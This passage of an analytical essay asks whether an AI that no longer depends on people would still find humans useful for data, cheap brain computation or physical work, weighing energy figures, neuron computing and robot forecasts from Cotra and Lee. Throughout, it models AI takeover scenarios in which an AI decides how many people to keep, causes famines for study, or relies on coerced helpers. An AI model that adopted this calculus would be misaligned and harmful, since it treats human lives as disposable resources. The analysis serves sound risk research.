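The total depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites studies that put speech at about 39 bits per second counting sounds and 13 counting words, so 10 is a reasonable order of magnitude for what people deliberately do. Each person's senses take in far more, about 10 million bits per second according to *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022), which gives roughly 2 to 100 for higher functions such as attention. Counting sensory input would bring the total for humanity to 80 million gigabits per second.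 But most of this is information about the world, which an AI could collect without people. To see a football match, for example, it could use a camera instead of the eyes of 60,000 spectators.

Neither figure includes the brain activity that turns what people see into what they do, which may be the most interesting part to a scientist. Information can also be important even when its bit rate is low. But the calculation does show that recording human behaviour would take very little equipment. An AI could keep everything people had ever typed or said in front of a microphone, and would only have to decide whether another year of data was worth the resources needed to support the people producing it.

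### What a small sample would miss

It is much harder to learn about rare people from a sample than to learn averages. If one person in a billion is born with a certain talent, then with about 130 million births a year, such a person is born every seven or eight years on average. In a population of 10,000 with the same birth rate, the average wait would be about six million years.

An AI could shorten the wait by choosing whom to keep, or by cloning. A superintelligence wouldn't need geniuses for their ideas, but it might still want to know how a human brain can produce a Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician. The strongest argument for keeping a large population is that an AI can't select for a trait nobody has noticed yet. Keeping fewer people would mean missing some discoveries, but that matters only to an AI that has a use for them, and further discoveries of the same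 kind become less valuable with each additional billion people.

An archive can't supply new cultural change, but a small population could supply some. Many living languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers, so a group of that size could keep a culture going and changing. But its culture would soon be quite unlike what eight billion people would have produced, partly because the group would be too small to support a film industry, a stock exchange and a space programme all at once.

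Much of what social scientists study happens between people. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, and a population of 8 billion has about $3\times10^{19}$. A bank run depends on depositors watching one another, so a random sample of depositors from different countries would never have one. To study a large society, an AI would need either a real one or a simulation good enough to reproduce it.

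Here the claim that small samples are enough is at its weakest. But keeping humanity as it is would be a poor way to study societies, because people everywhere now trade and talk with one another, and in some respects they form a single society. Suppose an AI wants to know the average of some quantity across all the societies that creatures like humans might form. If it studies $m$ separate societies with $n$ people in each, the variance of its estimate, which is the square of the standard error, is

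$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much societies differ from one another and $\sigma_w^2$ how much people differ within one. If both equal 1, a single society of 10,000 people gives a variance of 1.0001. Raising its population to 8 billion only brings this down to almost exactly 1. Two separate societies of 10,000 give about 0.5.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for keeping humanity as a guide to aliens, since studying more people wouldn't show how typical humans are. An AI that took the question seriously would want many separate societies. One reader of *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets, each with real people living under a sky that was fake beyond a certain distance. This would keep many humans alive, but to learn how famine affects a society, the AI would have to cause famines on some planets and not others.

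## Whether the human brain computes more cheaply than machines

An AI with nothing left to learn from people might still benefit from having them think for it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an AI data centre can use 100 million watts. If brains do the same mental work for less energy, premise 2 could hold for thinking even if it no longer held for data. The answer depends heavily on how much of a person's energy use one counts beyond the brain's.

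### From 20 watts to 660

An AI that wanted the brain would have to keep the rest of the body alive too, so the body's total power use is more relevant than the brain's alone. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts the whole body at about 100 watts, which is 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories. This leaves out the energy it takes to grow the food.

People also sleep, and they take a long time to grow up. Twenty years at 100 watts comes to

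$$100\ \text{W}\times 20\times 8{,}766\ \text{h}\approx 17.5\ \text{MWh}$$

per person, or a little less in reality, since small children use less than 100 watts. Suppose this person then works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Over all 60 years the body uses about 53 megawatt-hours (MWh) and supplies 80,000 hours of work, which averages out at about 660 watts for as long as the person is working. Somebody who worked 16 hours a day and never took a day off would still need about 225.

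An AI deciding whether to keep today's adults could ignore the energy already spent raising them, because it can't get that energy back. This lowers the 660 watts to about 440. But it would have to spend energy raising every later generation, and premise 4 requires the argument to hold for many generations.

### How much computing would match a brain

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried four ways of estimating it and consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to estimates of how many operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its abilities. He found estimates between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that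 $10^{15}$ would be enough, given the right software.

The chip company NVIDIA lists the speed of a 100-megawatt site filled with its current Vera Rubin chips. At 8-bit precision, which stores each number in 8 bits, the site can do $7\times10^{20}$ operations per second, or $7\times10^{12}$ per joule. At 16-bit precision it manages $1.6\times10^{12}$ per joule. Dividing Carlsmith's estimates by these figures gives the power a machine would need to match one brain:

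| Operations per second | Power at 8-bit precision | Power at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 1.4 watts | 6 watts |
| $10^{15}$ | 143 watts | 625 watts |
| $10^{17}$ | 14,000 watts | 63,000 watts |

At the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, machines already use less power than the brain alone. At the highest, a machine needs at least 700 times as much power as the brain, and about 20 times the lifetime figure of 660 watts for a person. At the central estimate and 8-bit precision, the machine needs seven times as much power as a brain and somewhat more than a body, but only about a fifth of 660 watts. The evidence is therefore consistent with either humans or machines using less power, and most of the uncertainty is about the brain rather than the chip.

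The chip figures are peak speeds. Real programs often run at half the peak or less, which would at least double the power the machine needs. But Carlsmith was estimating how much computing would be sufficient to match the brain, and an AI may need much less computing than a brain for the same task. For example, a pocket calculator does long division on a tiny fraction of a watt because it doesn't simulate a person doing it.

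The brain's advantage might not matter to a company that pays wages, even at the top of the range. At a US household price of about 17 cents per kWh, drawing 14,000 watts costs around $2.40 an hour, well below the minimum wage. An AI that kept people without paying them would compare resources instead of wages, so a twentyfold difference in energy could matter a good deal to it.

### Memory, and why machines work in batches

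Counting operations also leaves out memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, store 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 AI processors he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes, as does a single Rubin chip. If an AI needed as much memory as a brain, holding one copy would take about 200 to 2,000 Rubin chips, which would account for 0.5 to 5 megawatts of the site's power.

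Jacob Cannell (2022), an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, calculated in *Brain Efficiency* that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 graphics chips of the time just to fit in memory, and that those chips could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. Using that many chips for a single copy would be very wasteful, but with all 1,000 running, each copy would use the equivalent of about one chip.

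Language models already depend on this kind of sharing. Fetching a model's stored numbers from memory takes energy, and a chip can use them for many requests at once before fetching the next ones. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token, when the chip handles $b$ requests together, as roughly

$$E(b)=m+\frac{k}{b}$$

where $k$ is the energy for fetching the numbers and $m$ is the energy each request needs for itself. With one request, the chip pays all of $k$. With a hundred, each request pays a hundredth of it.

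Language models already use less energy than the human brain to produce ordinary text in bulk. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word and a 100-watt body uses 30. Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models in public benchmarks on NVIDIA chips used distinctly less than 6 joules per word when run with large batches. But words are a poor measure of thought, since a mathematician may think for an hour without speaking and a model may write thousands of words before giving a short answer.

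The brain can regain its energy advantage when a chip processes small batches. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports measurements on Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. An AI agent that worked through its steps one at a time, leaving the chip idle while other programs ran, used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded system. At that ratio, a model that needed 1 joule per word when fully loaded would need 63 joules, twice what a talking person's whole body uses per word.

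### Energy for a finished task

For an AI choosing between people and machines, the most useful comparison is the energy each needs to do the same work. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The table converts its central figures, in watt-hours (Wh), into the time a person could work on the same energy.

| AI task | Energy | Brain alone (20 W) | Whole body (100 W) | Lifetime share (660 W) |
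|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Answer after extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| A developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours | 3.3 hours |

Suppose a programmer would need four hours to do the coding agent's task. The programmer's brain would use 80 Wh in that time, less than the agent's 150 Wh, but the programmer's whole body would use 400 Wh. If the task took a person only half an hour, the agent would use more energy than the body, though still less than the lifetime figure.

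The energy figures for short answers are fairly solid. Five estimates for ordinary chat systems, including one that Google measured across its own machines, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. The figures for agents are much weaker, because they come from two people who multiplied the tokens in their own logs by estimates of the energy per token. One of them, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, estimated that his median session with Anthropic's Claude Code used about 0.6 kWh and his average day used 3.0 kWh, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. The daily average could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh, mostly because no company discloses how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed.

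Failed attempts make the comparison even harder. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports the energy used by two models, stored at 4-bit and 8-bit precision, on 29 automatically checked tasks. The 4-bit versions generally used less energy per token, but they sometimes needed so many more tokens that a completed task took up to 3.5 times as much energy. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task. Comparing AI with people requires that figure, which nobody has published for the strongest models.

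Bahi's figures also leave out training, chip manufacturing and idle machines. The human figures of 20 and 100 watts leave out the equivalents for people, such as childhood and sleep.

### Learning once and copying the result

The human brain learns using little energy. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life uses about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training larger models takes billions of watt-hours. The brain also keeps learning as it works, unlike a model with frozen weights.

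But a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. Suppose a training run uses 50 gigawatt-hours, enough energy to raise about 2,850 people to the age of 20. If the company then runs a million copies, each copy's share of the training energy is 50 kWh, about as much as a person gets from three weeks of food. Raising a million people would take 350 times as much energy as the training run. Even if developers had to repeat the training every year, it would use less energy than raising people, as long as they needed a large number of workers. If they needed only a handful, raising people would use less.

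Machines are also faster. Cannell notes that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and send signals at up to 100 metres per second, and that chips are about a million times faster on both counts. Thinking faster would take more power, though. He estimates that a machine built like a brain would use 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, so each thought would take the same energy but finish sooner. An AI competing with rivals might accept the higher power use in exchange for speed, an option people don't have because extra food can't make them think a thousand times faster.

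### The least energy that computing can use

If brains were already close to the limits of physics, machines could never beat them by much. One such limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. A bit may start as 0 or 1, but after erasure it is always 0, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by absorbing heat. For each bit, the heat is at least

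$$E_{\min}=kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Twenty watts would therefore cover nearly $7\times10^{21}$ erasures per second. Carlsmith used this kind of calculation as a rough ceiling, and thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than $10^{21}$ operations per second.

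Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the practical limit is much higher than Landauer's minimum, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of that practical limit, given its size. He says a bit stored with only the minimum energy would flip at random about half the time, so a reliable bit needs roughly 50 times more. He treats a wire as a chain of tiny segments, each of which uses energy to pass the bit on. He compares a synapse to a device that multiplies two numbers using varying amounts of electric charge, and calculates that 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 charged particles per multiplication. Adding up the wires and synapses, he gets a minimum of around one watt, compared with the ten or so he thinks the brain uses.

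His critics rejected each step. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply, a writer called DaemonicSigil pointed out that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit reliably. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. And a machine could multiply digitally, which requires at most about $5\times10^{-20}$ joules for two 8-bit numbers. At $10^{15}$ multiplications a second, that comes to 50 millionths of a watt. By this standard, the brain uses about 400,000 times the minimum energy, and a Rubin site uses nearly 3 million times the minimum.

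Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which, like brains, lose the energy of a bit whenever they erase it. He agreed that more exotic machines could eventually do better, but doubted that anyone would build them soon. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it does much less to show that brains will always be competitive.

Even the narrower claim has problems. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes explains why the wires in chips lose so much energy. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both, and because the loss rises with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about half a million times more energy than necessary. Byrnes thinks fixing this would be very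 hard but not impossible, and he doesn't expect it soon.

Another critic tested Cannell's limit against a cable that anyone can buy. Over 100 metres, the cable turns 0.906 watts of a one-watt signal into heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's minimum of about 10. The cable is far too thick to go inside a chip, but it shows that the minimum isn't a law of physics. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced prizes for this critic's two allies in the dispute, Byrnes and DaemonicSigil, and for Ege Erdil, who had suggested the cable test. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it, although he described himself as a layman.

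Two specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed for his report also thought the brain uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. The physicist Jess Riedel considered it very unlikely that the brain computes close to that limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). He suggested that nerves have many moving parts and need redundancy to work at all. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert expected a neuron to use far more than the minimum energy to send a single bit.

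Cannell may still be right that nobody will soon build a conventional machine a thousand times more energy-efficient than the brain. But that would barely support the usefulness argument, because a machine that only matched the brain, which he puts at ten watts, would use a tenth as much power as the whole human body.

### How quickly machines are improving

The brain's energy use has presumably changed very little in recorded history, while machines become more efficient every year. Google reported that its median text prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. NVIDIA projects that its Rubin systems will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation when running one particular model. For models that run on personal devices, *AgentStop* (2026) cites a steadier gain of two to three times a year in "intelligence per watt".

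These rates combine improvements in chips and software, so they don't show how fast the hardware alone is improving. The combined rates are probably more useful here, because this comparison is about the energy that a given piece of thinking takes. If efficiency grew two- to threefold each year, a machine that now needed 14,000 watts to match a brain would need 20 watts in six to ten years.

The gains may not last that long. Cannell thought in 2022 that chips were within a factor of ten to a hundred of their practical limits. Olin-Ammentorp, who is more optimistic, estimates that a synapse performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule, and that digital chips could match synapses over the next decade if current trends continue. A Rubin site, at 7 trillion operations per joule, already exceeds the lower figure.

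One reader of the Cannell contest objected that such comparisons mix different things. A chip's speed is exactly how many pairs of numbers it can multiply in a second, whereas a count of synaptic operations doesn't measure what a brain can accomplish. That is a good reason to trust measurements of finished tasks more, even though the ones for agents are still very rough.

### Computers made of living neurons

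Even if neurons turn out to be the most efficient way to think, an AI could grow neurons without growing people. One of Cannell's critics suggested that an AI might make very large masses of brain tissue and compute with them. Cannell replied that early demonstrations existed but were very far from practical use.

Researchers usually grow the tissue from stem cells and place it on a grid of electrodes, which can stimulate the neurons and record when they fire. In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' firing moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. Within five minutes of play their rallies were getting longer, though they still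 missed often.

Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained version, the CL1, in 2025 for about $35,000. It can keep neurons alive for up to six months. In early 2026 the company showed neurons on a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. They played better than random but far worse than a good human player. Ordinary software turned the game into electrical signals and the neurons' firing into moves, so it's hard to know how much of the skill came from the neurons.

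Other groups use organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue. A team at Indiana University reported in 2023 that an organoid could help tell eight speakers apart from recordings of Japanese vowels. Here too, a conventional program interpreted the tissue's activity. Accuracy rose from 51% to 78% after two days of training, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These results are signs of learning, but a cheap phone can do all of these tasks better, and no published result comes close to using living tissue for the work that language models do.

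The energy advantage also disappears in current devices. At the brain's rate, 800,000 neurons need about 0.0002 watts. A rack of 30 CL1 units reportedly uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 per unit, so nearly all of the energy goes to pumps, temperature control and electronics. The human body is a far better life-support system, since it uses only about 80 watts beyond the brain's 20. An adult also has two decades of learning that a new culture of neurons lacks. If an AI wanted to compute with neurons in the next few years, people would be by far the best source.

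In the longer run, larger masses of tissue could share pumps and electronics, as computers in a data centre share cooling. The tissue would not need limbs, and an AI could leave out the parts of the brain that handle hunger, boredom or the desire to leave. Growing tissue that thinks well might take a superintelligence, but an AI without that ability would also have trouble making full use of a human brain, because it could communicate with the brain only through speech, screens and the other slow channels that people use now. If an AI keeps people for their efficient neurons, every improvement in growing neurons gives it less reason to keep the rest of the person.

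## How long AI would need human bodies

Even an AI that could grow neurons without growing people might still want people for physical work. Miners, electricians, lorry drivers and chip-factory technicians help keep AI running, and machines can't yet do all of their work. Stock imagines an AI that wants huge quantities of rare earth minerals and leaves the digging to people because it is "too messy for robots". That would give the AI a reason to keep people, but only until it had robots that could dig.

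### What an AI would have to do for itself

*Self-sufficient AI* is AI with enough machinery to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed this milestone in January 2026 because she found the term AGI too vague. A population of AIs meets her test if it would keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died.

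Without people, today's AI would probably stop running within weeks. Power grids need operators and fuel deliveries, and data centres need constant repair. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions without much human help, but people eventually have to replace broken chips.

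Repairs would keep an AI running but wouldn't let it grow. For a while, it could run more copies of itself on the same chips by making its software more efficient. After that, Cotra says, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres for the chips and power stations to run them. Each step depends on many others. The most advanced etching machines have more than 100,000 parts, made in factories that need their own tools, chemicals, lorries and roads.

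In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Asterisk magazine's editor Clara Collier doubted that one could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably do most of the work. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together, and she expects something similar for physical jobs.

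Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, roughly 1% of humanity or less. Nobody has mapped the whole system, and she would like someone to do so and track how the number changes. Her guess may leave out the farmers, doctors and teachers whom those workers need, but even ten times as many people would be a small part of eight billion. So AI's need for human labour may not protect most people even now.

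An AI could also survive without people and still be better off with them. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages for any industry. Let $Y$ be what people and AI produce together, $Y_A$ what AI would produce without people, and $Y_H$ what people would produce without AI.

- *Adequacy*: $Y_A>0$. AI can just about do the work alone.
- *Parity*: $Y_A>Y_H$. Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
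- *Supremacy*: $Y_A>Y$. Output would rise if the people left.

Suppose people and machines together make 100 chips a day. If machines alone could make one, they would be adequate. If machines alone could make 40 and people alone could make 30, machines would have passed parity, but losing the people would still cut output by 60 chips a day. Supremacy begins when people contribute too little to justify feeding and dealing with them, which is close to saying that premise 3 of the usefulness argument has failed. Machines reached that stage in chess years ago. In the production of AI, they become self-sufficient well before supremacy, at about adequacy.

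### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

The differences between these forecasts matter a lot for anyone making policy today, but less for the usefulness argument. Premise 4 holds only if human labour stays worth having for as long as people hope to exist, and even Lee's median falls within the lifetime of many children alive now. Only the "never" outcome, which he gives a 10 to 20% chance, would protect people permanently, and he says he doesn't hold that view strongly. He thinks a sufficiently smart AI would probably find a solution, though it might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop.

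Lee bases his caution on robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars also took longer than he expected. Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations a decade ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

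Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee thinks the robots' bodies aren't good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra suspects that the software is a bigger problem than the hands.

One way to test this is to have a person operate the robot. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University used remote control to cook and do housework with Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two-fingered grippers. With a person in control, fairly crude hands could do useful work, which supports Cotra's view for household jobs but is weaker evidence about repairing a chip-making machine. Lee also allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

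Durability is his other concern. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If robots last $L$ years on average and factories make $P$ of them a year, the number in working order settles at

$$N=P\times L$$

Cotra says that manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Suppose they start at 10,000 a year, double production every year and want 10 million working robots.

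| Average working life | Production needed to keep 10 million working | Time to reach 10 million working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million a year | 10 years |
| 1 year | 10 million a year | 11 years |
| 1 week | 520 million a year | About 17 years |

While robot production is doubling, it makes little difference whether a robot lasts one year or ten, because most robots are new. If robots lasted only a week, that would add about seven years to the time AI needs human bodies. In Lee's example, though, the robot fails after a week because its elbow motor wears out, and replacing the motor takes much less than replacing the robot. Robots that could replace each other's motors would remove much of the problem, so durability depends partly on the skills that Cotra expects AI to gain.

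Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. With the same yearly doubling, it would take 13 years to reach 100 million and 17 to reach a billion. He and Cotra therefore seem to roughly agree on how fast production could grow, but Lee doesn't think anyone has yet built the robot that would start that growth.

### Skills that nobody has written down

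An AI with plenty of good robots might still not know how to run a chip factory. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Some evidence for this comes from Arizona. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, delayed its first factory there by about a year. It blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. By late 2024, the Arizona factory was reportedly producing at least as high a share of working chips as similar factories in Taiwan. The know-how transferred within a few years, but only with experienced people there to teach it.

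Cotra expects AI to get around the problem in one of two ways. Companies could train AI on these jobs while the experts are still working, since chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would pay well. Or an AI could become good enough at learning to read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would speed up a chip factory much, because he thinks most of the routine work is probably automated already and people stay on to fix what breaks.

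Her first route seems likely to succeed for most jobs, and it doesn't require a superintelligence. Unwritten knowledge protects people only until someone records it, and employers have good reasons to do so even if they have no interest in making AI independent. For example, an experienced technician may retire.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots offers some evidence about both hands and software. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model in November. According to *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026), it controlled a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each car needed, with a 96% success rate.

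Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes robots whose hands have five fingers and can move in 22 independent ways. DeepMind trained the system on 5,000 hours of touch data, which partly answers the worry that robots have no such data to learn from. In the laboratory, the robots tied a bow on a gift box and moved liquid with a pipette. Depending on the task, they succeeded 30 to 100% more often than with the previous version.

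A 96% success rate is good in a trial but poor for an unstaffed factory. If each tray had an independent 4% chance of failure, a robot would complete 25 trays without a mistake only 36% of the time. Kanishka Rao of DeepMind said that eliminating the last 4% of failures would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada added that developers have to choose between great accuracy at a few jobs and the ability to do many. This is the pattern Lee describes, in which a machine does nearly all of a job and a person stays nearby to do the rest.

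Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models instead. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It practiced each of ten tasks five times, then made ten scored attempts at each in rooms it hadn't seen, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

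Housework was much harder. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Robots designed for homes do better but are slow. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one that served breakfast in under eight minutes but took more than five minutes to tidy four books.

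Some of the weakness comes from how a model connects to the robot. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the same robots. Models mostly failed when they set the movements of each joint, and none could make a humanoid stand up from the floor. They did much better when they gave instructions to a separate network already trained to move the robot. A controller has to react about 83 times a second to keep a legged robot balanced in real time, but the language models reacted less than once every two seconds.

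The same robots did much better with better control, which supports Cotra's view that software is the main obstacle. The models are also improving. Claude Opus 4 got a combined score of 0.115 across the robots and tasks, and the later Claude Mythos Preview got 0.389. But nearly all of these tests took place in simulators, where motors don't wear out and grit doesn't get into the joints, so they can't settle Lee's worry about durability.

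### People with cameras and earpieces

Long before robots can do everything, AI might direct people to do the work robots can't. Cotra suggests a stage at which unskilled workers wear head-mounted cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people affordably, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

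Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra thinks that with millions of robots, thousands of people might be enough. Lee, who isn't sure of the figure, suggests tens of millions because the jobs left for people are spread all over the world. If an AI needs copper from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when the machinery jams. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

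Suppose an AI's industry has a million sites, and each needs one hour of human help a week. At 40 hours a week each, 25,000 people could do that work. But if the help is always urgent and one person can cover only ten nearby sites, the AI needs 100,000 people, and several times that to cover nights and weekends. Lee is right that the number of people needed won't fall as fast as the amount of work. An AI could need fewer people if it built fewer, larger sites close together, or kept spare machines at each site so that repairs could wait.

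The number of people an AI needs matters for safety. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers. Human usefulness would then give the AI a reason to preserve only that group.

This arrangement would also help to end the AI's need for technicians, because a camera that lets it see what a technician is doing also records how the technician does it. Each repair would give the AI another example of the unwritten knowledge that Lee thinks it lacks, much as the workers in India taught robots to fold towels by filming themselves doing it.

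In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an "industrial explosion". It argues that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing people better. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

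Forethought also expects the growth to speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes five doublings, the first five would take five years, the next five would take two and a half, and so on. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite within ten years, so some physical limit has to slow the growth before then.

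One reader of the work objected that solar power sets such a limit, because a factory can't copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make the copy. If a panel takes $\tau$ years to generate the energy that went into making it, and a share $f$ of all energy goes into making new panels, the doubling time is

$$T=\frac{\tau\ln 2}{f}$$

A typical solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. If half of all energy went into new panels and the rest into robots, mines and everything else, the system would double in size every 1.4 years. That is slower than Forethought's figure but far faster than human populations, which have rarely doubled in less than 20 years.

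### The case for a body that heals

The strongest case that AI would have a lasting need for human bodies rests on places where machines are hard to keep running. In a tropical rainforest, heat makes it harder to cool a robot's chips, damp corrodes its contacts, insects get into its joints, and falling trees and mudslides cut its power supply. People heal when they are hurt, can live on food that grows in the forest, and raise children who learn to do the same. Swamps, mountains and disaster zones cause machines similar trouble. On this view, an AI that wanted work done in such places would do better to leave it to people than to use machines.

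Supporters add that human work includes many odd tasks, each too rare to be worth automating. Someone who is a passable plumber, programmer and storyteller might be the best person in town for a job that needs all three. People find these niches without anyone planning it, while an AI might use a lot of computing to find them. It might also want people to notice things that its models didn't predict.

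These are real advantages, and self-repair is probably the hardest for engineers to match. Lee compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes beat birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Steel and plastic may never match living tissue at some tasks.

Plants store very little of the sunlight that reaches them, which weakens the advantage of local fuel. The biologists Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated in 2008 that most plants can store no more than 4.6% of the energy in sunlight through photosynthesis, and plants such as maize no more than 6%. Farms get much less. An American maize field yields about 1.1 kilograms of grain per square metre a year, which contains roughly 4.7 kWh of food energy. That square metre receives about 1,500 kWh of sunlight a year, so the grain holds 0.3% of it.

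The body then turns only about one eighth of the food's energy into work. A fit labourer can deliver about 75 watts of mechanical work for eight hours, or 0.6 kWh a day. Muscles are at best about 25% efficient, so this work takes 2.4 kWh of food energy on top of the 2.4 kWh the body uses in a day anyway, for a total of 4.8 kWh.

A machine can run on solar power, and a common solar panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity. In 2019, large batteries on the American grid returned 82% of the energy put into them, according to the US Energy Information Administration. A good industrial electric motor is about 90% efficient.

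| Step | Crop and muscle | Panel, battery and motor |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sunlight | 0.3% | 20% |
| Storage | Losses ignored | 82% |
| Turning stored energy into work | 12.5% | 90% |
| Sunlight that becomes work | 0.04% | 15% |

The machine gets about 400 times as much work from the same sunlight as a human body does. That figure assumes a large industrial motor, so it overstates the advantage for robots, whose small motors and gears lose more energy. But even if a robot's body wasted as much energy as a human one, it would still get about 55 times as much work, or about 27 times if the panels had to be spaced out to cover only half the ground.

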